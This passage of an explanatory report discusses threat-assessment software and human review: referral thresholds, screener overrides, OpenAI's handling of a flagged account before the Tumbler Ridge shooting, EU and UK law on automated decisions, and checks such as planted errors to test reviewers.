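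To choose between explanations, the team has to ask what else would be true if each were correct. If the man wants to plead his case in person, he has probably tried before, and someone at the office would remember. If he is preparing an attack, he may have stopped asking for anything because he no longer expects the office to help. The question about the door fits both explanations about equally, so it should hardly change the team's estimate of the risk, but the team can still use it to decide where to put the officer.

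Writing out how harm might happen can also reveal a danger that nobody searched for. The software was used to look for threats to the member, but a man who has lost his appeal and can get a rifle may be more dangerous to himself than to the member. An officer at the side door would not reduce that risk. The brother might be able to help with both dangers, which is a reason to speak to him even if the team thinks an attack is very unlikely.

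The team should write down its reasons on Thursday, before anyone knows what will happen on Friday. If one of the three members wanted a police visit, the record should include that view and the reasons for it. Once they know whether an attack happened, the members are likely to remember their earlier level of worry as matching the outcome.

Assessors need the authority to depart from the software's output, telephone people outside the office and send an officer to visit. If they can only recommend, the person who accepts or rejects the recommendation makes the decision and must read the material too.

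Professional judgement also takes time. A unit that receives 40 files a day might have three assessors, each with six hours for casework. A first look at ten minutes a file uses nearly seven of the 18 hours. The remaining 11 hours are enough to assess five files properly, at a little over two hours each. Whatever the unit's written policy, a file gets a proper assessment in practice only if it is among the day's five most worrying. On a bad day, the sixth file may not get one even though it is more worrying than any that arrived the day before.

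### Setting the threshold

A threshold is the level of evidence at which someone passes a case on or acts on it. A simple calculation shows how the costs of a miss and a false alarm enter. Acting is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than what it costs, so:

threshold probability = cost of acting ÷ (share of the risk that the action removes × harm of an attack)

The harm of an attack is the cost of a miss. The cost of acting includes everything that a false alarm does to an innocent man, as well as the officers' time. Suppose the team puts the harm of an attack at 10,000 units and makes these guesses about each action:

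| Action | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Act if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Officer at the side door | 5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Conversation with the brother | 2 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Police visit to the man | 30 | 30% | 1% |
| Arrest | 2,000 | 90% | 22% |

If the team thinks the chance of an attack is 0.5%, it should post the officer and speak to the brother, but not send police to the man's home. Posting the officer would halve the risk to 0.25%, which is still high enough to justify speaking to the brother. If a police visit is as likely to humiliate the man as to calm him, it doesn't reduce the risk, so it wouldn't be justified however likely an attack was.

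Nobody can check the 0.5% estimate, and the other figures are also guesses, but the calculation still shows which choices depend on them. The team could halve its estimate and still justify posting the officer, but it would have to multiply it by more than forty to justify an arrest. A label such as "high risk" cannot show this because it sets a single threshold for actions that need very different amounts of evidence.

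Deciding how many unnecessary police visits are acceptable to prevent one attack is a value judgement, and neither the programmer nor the assessor on duty should make it alone. The head of the unit can set the number in advance, with advice from police, clinicians and someone who can speak for the people wrongly visited. An assessor who decides it case by case will be tempted to change it after frightening news reports.

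The software needs a lower threshold than the people do, since a false flag costs only a few minutes of reading.

Doubtful cases should go to a second reader, preferably from another profession, who forms a view before hearing the first reader's. The unit should also reread a sample of the cases that fell just below the threshold, because nobody complains about a wrongly closed case until someone gets hurt, whereas the subject of an unnecessary police visit may complain.

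### When an override helps

In the pension case the software only measures, so the team has no machine verdict to override, but child protection staff often have one. For example, a hotline might use a formula that scores each report of suspected abuse based on administrative records, such as earlier reports about the family. The formula does not use the text of documents or what the caller says. The call screener hears the caller, sees the score and decides whether to open an investigation.

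Suppose the hotline receives 1,000 reports and has staff to investigate 200. The score selects 200 families. The screeners drop 40 of them and add 40 others. Whether this helps depends on how many children are in danger in the families they dropped, compared with the families they added:

| Invented example | In danger among the 40 dropped | In danger among the 40 added | Effect on endangered children reached |
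|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Screeners act on facts the score lacks | 4 | 10 | 6 more |
| Screeners weigh the same records differently | 12 | 4 | 8 fewer |

In the first row, a screener might drop a family because the child has moved to a grandmother's home, or add one because the caller saw a fresh injury. These facts are broken legs in Meehl's sense. In the second row, the screener has only the facts the formula uses but judges them differently. Research comparing experts with formulas suggests that such overrides usually make predictions worse, as they seem to have done in the baseball experiment.

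A screener should also override a score that is plainly wrong. If a database fault drops a family's history, the formula may give a low score to a family with six earlier reports. A screener who can open the records will notice the contradiction, which the score alone would not reveal. Giving screeners time to read the records therefore protects against software faults as well as gaps in what the software covers.

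The screener should name the fact behind each override. A colleague can check "the child now lives elsewhere" but not "the family seems fine". Colleagues should also compare the reasons across racial groups, because a screener may accept an excuse from one family that they would reject from another. The overall override rate reveals neither problem, since it is the same in both rows of the table.

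### The account that OpenAI closed

A different problem arose in 2025, when OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account and people at the company decided not to call the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts another 27 wounded.

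OpenAI had closed the account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

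Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the account was detected by systems that scan for misuse, including the possible furthering of violence. According to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), one of the lawsuits over the shooting describes the account as flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". In September, the public still did not know what the user and the chatbot had written.

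A company with hundreds of millions of users has reasons to set a high threshold for referrals. CGTN (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge the company tries to balance privacy against public safety and to avoid the unintended effects of overly broad referrals. People also message chatbots about violence because they are writing a novel, reading the news or feeling frightened.

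The word "imminent" is the weakest part of the test because it concerns timing, and a person can be very likely to attack someone eventually without being about to do it. The shooting came eight months after the ban. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, reviewers could have judged the timing correctly in June 2025 and still not called the police. A threat assessment team would put such a case on a list and look at it again in a month.

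The ban made that harder because it ended the conversations on the account that OpenAI was watching, and the user opened another. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company found the second account only after police released the attacker's name. Closing an account stops one use of the product but does little about the person's intentions, and it can cut off the best source of information about those intentions.

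### Who made the decision

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting, from survivors, victims' families, the school district and the province. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges in its suit that the company's leaders rejected this advice and that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles such conversations. No court had tested these allegations when Weichel (2026) described the suit in September, in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s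 chat history*.

Other complaints allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told NPR that the head of that team had no part in the original decision and that public relations played no role. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that they set and apply the standards for referral.

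If the plaintiffs are right, the people who read the conversations were overruled by others, who should have had to read the same material and sign their reasons. If OpenAI is right, the threshold is more at fault than whoever applied it. A dated record of who read what, who recommended what and why would help show which account is correct. Either way, OpenAI wrote the standard, applied it and decided the doubtful cases itself. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining such safety systems are those who profit from them.

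Outsiders have struggled to see the evidence. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September. OpenAI then asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that on 3 December a US judge ruled that most of the conversations could become public, with specific guidance on weapons and explosives removed.

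OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the lawsuits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot. One plaintiff compares the company to a psychotherapist, who can have a duty under California law to protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The court has scheduled a hearing for 11 February 2027.

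Hindsight makes the reviewers' task look easier than it was. One account that OpenAI did not refer to the police is now widely known because a massacre followed, but nobody outside the company knows how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025 and led to no violence. Nor can anyone know what the police would have done with a referral. To judge the referral threshold fairly, an investigator would have to read all the cases near it without knowing how they ended.

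### What OpenAI changed

Michigan Public (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. By then the company had changed its referral criteria to allow for the fact that someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary writes that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it closed in June 2025.

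The letter says the work with experts on the criteria took place "several months ago". It was written 16 days after the shooting, so at least some of this work came before the attack. A search through recently closed cases might have found the account in time, depending on when the new criteria took effect, but the letter mentions no such search. Any team that lowers its threshold should review the closed cases that fell just short of the old one. These are a small share of all its closed cases, and they are the most likely to meet the new threshold.

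OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as it stood in April:

1. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time.
3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, finds a breach of the rules or passes the case on.
4. Investigators assess the more serious cases using structured criteria, with outside expertise for the difficult ones.
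5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

This approach is close to structured professional judgement, and people do the work that needs context. The post does not include the criteria or identify who makes the final decision. The risk also still has to be imminent, which excludes the user who may attack someone next winter.

OpenAI has some options short of calling the police. It can notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress, and in April it was about to let adults name a trusted contact. These measures are mainly for users who may harm themselves. When a user may harm others, a relative could be the right person to call or the intended victim, and a reviewer reading only the chat may not be able to tell which.

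### Two hundred referrals

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or over two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no number of users or conversations, and no breakdown by country or result. The total may or may not have risen, and any rise could be due to a lower threshold, better detection or more people planning violence.

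Looser criteria will catch more attackers and many more people who would never have attacked anyone. Suppose investigators examine 10,000 accounts, and ten of the users would go on to attack someone:

| Invented example | Future attackers referred | Others referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User must state target, means and timing | 3 | 47 | 6% |
| Flexible criteria | 6 | 494 | 1.2% |

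The flexible rule finds three more attackers and sends the police the names of 447 more harmless people, about 150 for each additional attacker. That may be worthwhile if the police respond with a careful conversation, but it looks much worse if they make an arrest, and OpenAI does not control which they choose.

OpenAI linked to two cases in support of its referrals. In one, police in Brazil arrested a farmer who had allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the boy's life. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators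 could not see whether he had raised the idea himself or was answering a suggestion.

The case is also an odd illustration, because the man cannot be one of the 200. He was released on 13 August after 54 days, so he must have entered custody around 20 June, which means OpenAI referred him before the third quarter began.

In the related field of child exploitation, OpenAI already publishes regular counts of its reports to the US clearing house. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. The company has promised a report on violence prevention every six months, starting in early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to particular figures.

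The most useful figure would be the number of cases that investigators examined and did not refer. Two hundred referrals from 400 investigations would imply a very different threshold from 200 out of 40,000. Outsiders would also need to know how many of the people OpenAI decided not to report went on to hurt someone. A count of referrals alone would have missed the Tumbler Ridge account, because OpenAI never referred it.

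## What the law counts as a human decision

Suppose a team sends two officers to a man's home after a risk assessment, and he complains that a computer picked him for the visit. The team has a record of its reasons and the names of the three people who made the decision. In Europe, how much that record helps the team depends on which law he invokes. Under data protection law, the outcome depends on how much people contributed to the decision. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, it depends mainly on what the software is for, so the three names make little difference.

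### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

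Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision is still "solely" automated if a person only clicks "approve". For the decision to count as human, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but kept the factors and weights secret, and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

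The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges also wanted to ensure that applicants could get an explanation. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe them one, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria and a refused mobile phone contract, the same court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

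The SCHUFA judgment doesn't specify how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it, and a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that assessors are relying on the score. If a score is right 95% of the time, an assessor who reads every file carefully will usually agree with it, and so will one who reads none of them. Their decisions will differ mainly in the cases the score gets wrong.

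The reasoning affects the three usual kinds of output differently. A list of indicators, with the messages behind them, gives the team no verdict to adopt. Someone still has to decide what 31 mentions of a rifle mean, so it would be hard to call the list a decision. But if the unit has a fixed rule to send officers whenever the software finds both a mention of a firearm and a question about someone's movements, the list determines the outcome, however many people look at it first.

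A ranked list can determine which files nobody has time to read. Article 22 protects people from decisions that significantly affect them, so a man whom the police leave alone because of his low rank has little ground for complaint. But a low rank can significantly affect a woman on a list of possible victims of partner violence, because it may mean that nobody comes to help her.

A total score is the closest to the credit score SCHUFA sold. The Violence Risk Index adds up markers for whole groups. If a police force used a similar total for individuals and visited nearly everyone above 70, the total would work like SCHUFA's score, even if an officer signed off each visit. It also matters what the score leads to, since an arrest clearly has a significant effect on the person, but posting an officer at a side door probably does not.

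However, the GDPR does not cover police work to prevent or investigate crime. A separate directive does, and its Article 11 contains a similar rule. The SCHUFA judgment interpreted only the GDPR, so the man's lawyer would have to persuade a court to apply the same reasoning to the police.

### Purpose under the AI Act

The AI Act permits the uses of AI it lists as high-risk, but the provider (whoever develops the system or has it developed) must manage its risks, test its accuracy and keep records, and the organisation that uses it also has duties. For law enforcement, the list includes software that assesses how likely someone is to commit a crime or become the victim of one, and software that profiles people in the course of detecting or investigating crimes. The team's software could qualify on two grounds, since the member of parliament is a potential victim.

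An AI system can be classified as high-risk even when a person is in charge. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this is because human involvement cannot change what a system is for. One example in the guidelines is a system that scores how likely detained young suspects are to reoffend. It is high-risk even though officials consider the score alongside other information and make every decision themselves.

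A disclaimer in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses also does little to help a provider whose sales material promotes them, because the European Commission would look at the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents together. Users can take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. A police team that gives a general-purpose language model a coding guide and has it rate suspects should check whether it has taken on these duties.

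Whether software is on the law-enforcement list also depends on whose behalf it is used. In the European Commission's draft, an accounting firm that searches for money laundering to meet its own legal obligations is not acting for the police, so its software is not on the list. By the same logic, a chatbot company's software for screening conversations on its own initiative would probably not be on the list either, even if the company later reports a user. The Act does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for national security.

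### Four exceptions, read narrowly

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system on the high-risk list if it performs one of four kinds of task. The idea is that these tasks do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The draft guidelines give examples on both sides of each line:

| Exception | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or ranking them |
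| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Evaluating the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the decisions |
| Preparatory task | Collecting and pre-sorting records for a probation officer's case file | Recommending an outcome in the case |

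The preparatory task matters most to a hybrid arrangement because it includes searching and indexing. The European Commission considers the task's role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human judgement. Software can qualify as preparatory if it supplies general background, but not if it evaluates the particular case, even when a person reads the evaluation and then decides.

Ranking is the difficult case for a team with too much to read. In the draft, visa software loses its exemption if it hides documents or ranks them in a way that evaluates them. This seems right, since the messages about Sunday lunches were so far down the team's list. Sorting the search results by date would be legally safer than sorting them by how worrying they look, but it would slow down a unit with forty files a day.

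Providers cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless parts. If one program extracts mentions of weapons and a second turns them into a danger score, the European Commission would assess the two together, and the first would lose any exemption it might have had on its own. A program keeps its exemption only if it is separable from the rest of the system and does not feed into results that materially influence the case.

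None of the four exceptions applies to a system that does profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height need not be profiling, because it involves no assessment or prediction. On this definition, "message 2,114 mentions a rifle" describes a message, while "fixation: present" evaluates the man who wrote it. The draft treats software that flags social media users for possible extremist affiliation as profiling. It does not discuss threat assessment checklists, so applying the definition to them is an inference.

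Providers assess for themselves whether an exception applies. They must document the assessment and register the system, and authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exceptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

### Draft guidelines and postponed duties

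As of early December 2026, the guidelines still appear to be a draft. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May, and the consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission aims to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that national authorities are expected to follow it.

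The duties for the uses discussed here were due to start in August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that existing systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, so a police force could use an old high-risk tool for years before the new duties apply to that tool.

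### Oversight duties and a ban

Human involvement is compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask what part the system played, even if a person made the decision.

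Article 5 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits AI that assesses the risk of someone committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, as long as that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

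The word "already" means that the allowance requires facts that predate the prediction. If a police force generates a prediction and then asks an officer to review it, the review alone does not meet this requirement. The European Commission considers the condition met when there is already a reasonable suspicion against the person.

### Britain and Wisconsin

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also loosens the restrictions on solely automated decisions, provided that the person can learn about the decision, contest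 it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A similar test applies to the police.

The British test starts from what the person did, whereas SCHUFA started from the score's effect on the outcome. Suppose an assessor spends an hour on each file and still follows the score 98% of the time. The time spent would be good evidence of a human decision in Britain, but under SCHUFA following the score that often might be enough for the score itself to count as the decision.

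In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the judge's stated reasons. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that indicated a high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the assessment and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a formula whose weights the company kept secret, that the score described groups of offenders instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

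The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not let a score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. The sentencing judge had said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without COMPAS.

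This rule is hard to enforce. A judge who has seen a "high risk" label can sincerely list other reasons for a decision without knowing how much the label affected the weight they gave those reasons. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, and an appeal court can check this only by reading the judge's own explanation. Under SCHUFA, outsiders can at least collect relevant evidence by measuring how often the outcome follows the score. Loomis also never obtained the weights COMPAS used, whereas European courts now require an explanation of the principles applied.

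### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Article 22, Loomis and the British Act are examples of these approaches.

Green's first objection is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and explanations often fail to help. The experiments on automation bias give this some support, since physicians who had to check every cited passage still often abandoned correct answers. Green's second objection is that ineffective human oversight can make a bad algorithm look acceptable and shift blame from whoever built or bought the system to the official who failed to catch the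 error. Green would instead make agencies show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that their form of oversight works, and then put the proposal to public, democratic review.

One reply is that the results depend on the arrangement, since the tie-break method usually did better than showing one person the machine's advice. This is a reason not to give up on human oversight altogether, but it doesn't really contradict Green, who wants evidence for each arrangement.

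Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer another reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They point out that people do more in these systems than correct mistakes. A person can hear someone's side, take responsibility for the outcome or slow down a process that would otherwise run too fast. The man with the pension grievance may reasonably want to speak to somebody, even if that person is no better than the software at predicting violence. But an agency that includes a person for these reasons should not also cite that person as proof that its decisions are accurate.

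Green's objection applies less to the AI Act than to the other rules because the Act does not rely on human oversight alone. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and adding a person does not exempt the provider from them. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, sufficient human involvement takes a decision outside the rule, so an organisation has an incentive to overstate that involvement. The objection is strongest for Article 22 and for Loomis, where the judge's own discretion was the main protection.

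### Three systems, classified

Suppose an EU police force considers three programs for the pension case. The classifications below follow the Act and the draft guidelines, but a court could disagree.

The first program transcribes the voicemails, removes duplicates, finds every mention of a firearm, a place or a date, and shows the passages in date order with the whole file available. It is probably not high-risk, because it prepares the file much as in the probation example and neither evaluates the man nor suggests what to do. It would become high-risk if it hid the messages without matches or passed its results to a program that scored him.

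The second program codes each of the eighteen TRAP-18 indicators as present or absent, quotes the evidence and gives no total. It is probably high-risk, even though it only measures and the assessors draw the conclusion. Several indicators, such as fixation, mental disorder and failed relationships, evaluate the man himself, so the program profiles him and no exception can apply. The provider could argue that the program merely turns unstructured text into structured data, which the Act's preamble gives as an example of a narrow procedural task, but that argument might work for "mentions a rifle" and not for "fixation". Once the duties apply, the force can still use the program if it has trained overseers and the other safeguards in place.

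The third program reads the messages and scores the man from 0 to 100 for how likely he is to attack the member. If he has already made a criminal threat, the score could support an assessment based on that fact, and the program would be high-risk. In the current file, he has complained, mentioned a rifle that he may lawfully use and asked about a door. A score based on these messages may fall under the ban. The provider could argue that the messages are actions, not personality traits, but the ban also covers profiling, which includes predicting behaviour from personal data. The force should not wait until December 2027 to settle this, because the ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

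## Monitoring the arrangement in use

Suppose the police force buys the program that codes the eighteen TRAP-18 indicators and quotes its evidence, and trains assessors to oversee it. The head of the unit still needs to know whether the assessors catch the program's mistakes. The answer may be different a year later, because the supplier may have updated the model twice and the staff will be used to it.

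### A trial before full use

The unit can start with closed files, say 300 of them, and have each one coded in three ways: by an assessor alone, by the program alone, and by an assessor using the program. Two different assessors code each file, because someone who has already coded it can't read it afresh, and the unit picks at random which of them uses the program. A panel that has seen none of the answers decides the correct codes. The unit can then compare the program's results with those of the assessors who used it, to see whether assessors improve the program's results or make them worse.

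Before anyone sees a result, the unit should choose its main measure, such as the share of weapon mentions and questions about someone's movements that each method finds. Testing all eighteen indicators separately raises the chance of a lucky finding. If the program made no difference to any of them and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

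Closed case files can show whether the program measures risk well, but finding out whether it makes anyone safer takes a live trial that randomly selects which cases come with the machine's output. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran one in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide each morning which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The score was based on past records and did not use the new allegation. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although teams investigated about the same share of families with or without the score.

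Two features of Grimon and Mills's trial are worth copying. A family reported again kept its original assignment, so the comparison group never received the score during the trial. The outcomes came from statewide hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. Grimon and Mills named six hospital measures in advance, but not how they would combine them. The combined index improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), so a slightly different way of combining the measures might have given a less clear result. They could not let the score decide alone, for legal and practical reasons. They calculate that people with the score did better than the score alone would have, but nobody has tested this.

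A second trial supports the same conclusion. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. A later report is weaker evidence than a hospital record because somebody has to notice the harm and report it.

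### Planted errors

Once the program is in daily use, nobody has time to code every file three ways. Airports have a similar problem, since a security officer may work for years without seeing a bomb. Many airports therefore use software that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of real luggage and records whether the officer notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under EU rules, officers at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before screening again. At the airport in the study, officers caught 88% of the projected items.

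The unit can plant errors in the program's output in the same way. For example, someone changes "his brother sold the rifle" to "he owns a rifle", moves a date, or deletes a correct finding. Reviewers know that there are planted errors but not where they are. Whoever keeps the list of planted errors must reverse all of them before anybody acts on the file.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%. The 95% interval for their catch rate runs from roughly 45% to 74%. If the machine makes 500 errors in 10,000 entries, reviewers will miss about 200, but could plausibly miss anywhere from 130 to 275. Planting 200 errors would narrow the interval to between about 53% and 67%, if reviewers still caught 60%.

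The average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose reviewers caught 24 of 25 planted false findings but only 6 of 25 planted omissions, which is still 30 out of 50. If 400 of the machine's 500 real errors are omissions, about 308 errors would get past review, instead of the 200 that the average implies. Omissions probably are harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports this difficulty from simulations. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts with errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A unit cannot assume that its own reviewers resemble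 either group.

Planted errors also have to look real. When 51 airport officers rated 600 of the composite images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. An officer who learns to spot fakes can score well without being good at finding bombs. The program's own past mistakes are the unit's best source of realistic errors.

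A catch rate measured this way may still overstate how well reviewers would do without planted errors, because people are worse at finding rare things and planting makes errors more common. This is one reason airports use planting. If the unit stopped planting errors, its reviewers might well become less alert.

### Why 99% agreement can mean two things

In 2019 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) explains that these reviewers' decisions may legally count as solely automated. But a reviewer who checks a very accurate system will also agree with it nearly always.

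Planted errors separate the two cases. If reviewers rarely "correct" an entry that was right, then:

- real errors = corrections ÷ share of planted errors caught
- errors that survive = real errors − corrections

Here are two reviewers who each check 10,000 entries and change 100 of them:

| Invented example | Agreement with the machine | Planted errors caught | Real errors, estimated | Errors that survive |
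|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful reviewer, good program | 99% | 90% | 111 | 11 |
| Careless reviewer, poor program | 99% | 10% | 1,000 | 900 |

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret without such a test. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words that physicians changed in AI-drafted notes ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Some of this variation reflects differences in the work, since ear, nose and throat specialists changed far more than family doctors did, and some may reflect personal taste. The percentages alone do not show which physicians missed mistakes.

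### Other routine checks

Planted errors test only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, a second assessor can code a few randomly chosen files each week without seeing the program's codes or the first assessor's. This takes far longer per file, but it can uncover errors that the program and the first assessor share.

The unit should also read a sample of the messages the program did not flag, as in the elusion test used in legal review. A weekly sample of 100 is too small to be informative on its own, but a year of samples totals 5,200 messages. If none of them is relevant, the share of relevant messages among all unflagged ones is probably below 0.06%, provided the program and the messages have stayed much the same.

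Override rates should be broken down by assessor and by the machine's answer. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who reads the applications that software has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager's overall rate of agreement might look healthy even though the rejections get almost no review. The equivalent in threat assessment is an assessor who studies the files the machine rates as high risk but accepts its low ratings with little scrutiny.

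Comparisons between assessors are fair only if files are assigned at random, and even then small differences mean little. If everyone overrides 10% of entries on average, an assessor with 200 entries could make about 12 to 28 overrides by chance. A total of four would be far enough below that range to be worth discussing with the assessor. The ICO's *Human review* recommends logging each override with its reason, giving reviewers a manageable caseload, and running "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information.

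Reading time can expose only the most obvious cases of assessors not reading the material. At 250 words a minute, 5,000 words of quoted messages take twenty minutes, so an assessor who signs them off after two minutes has not read them. An assessor who keeps the file open for an hour may have been doing something else.

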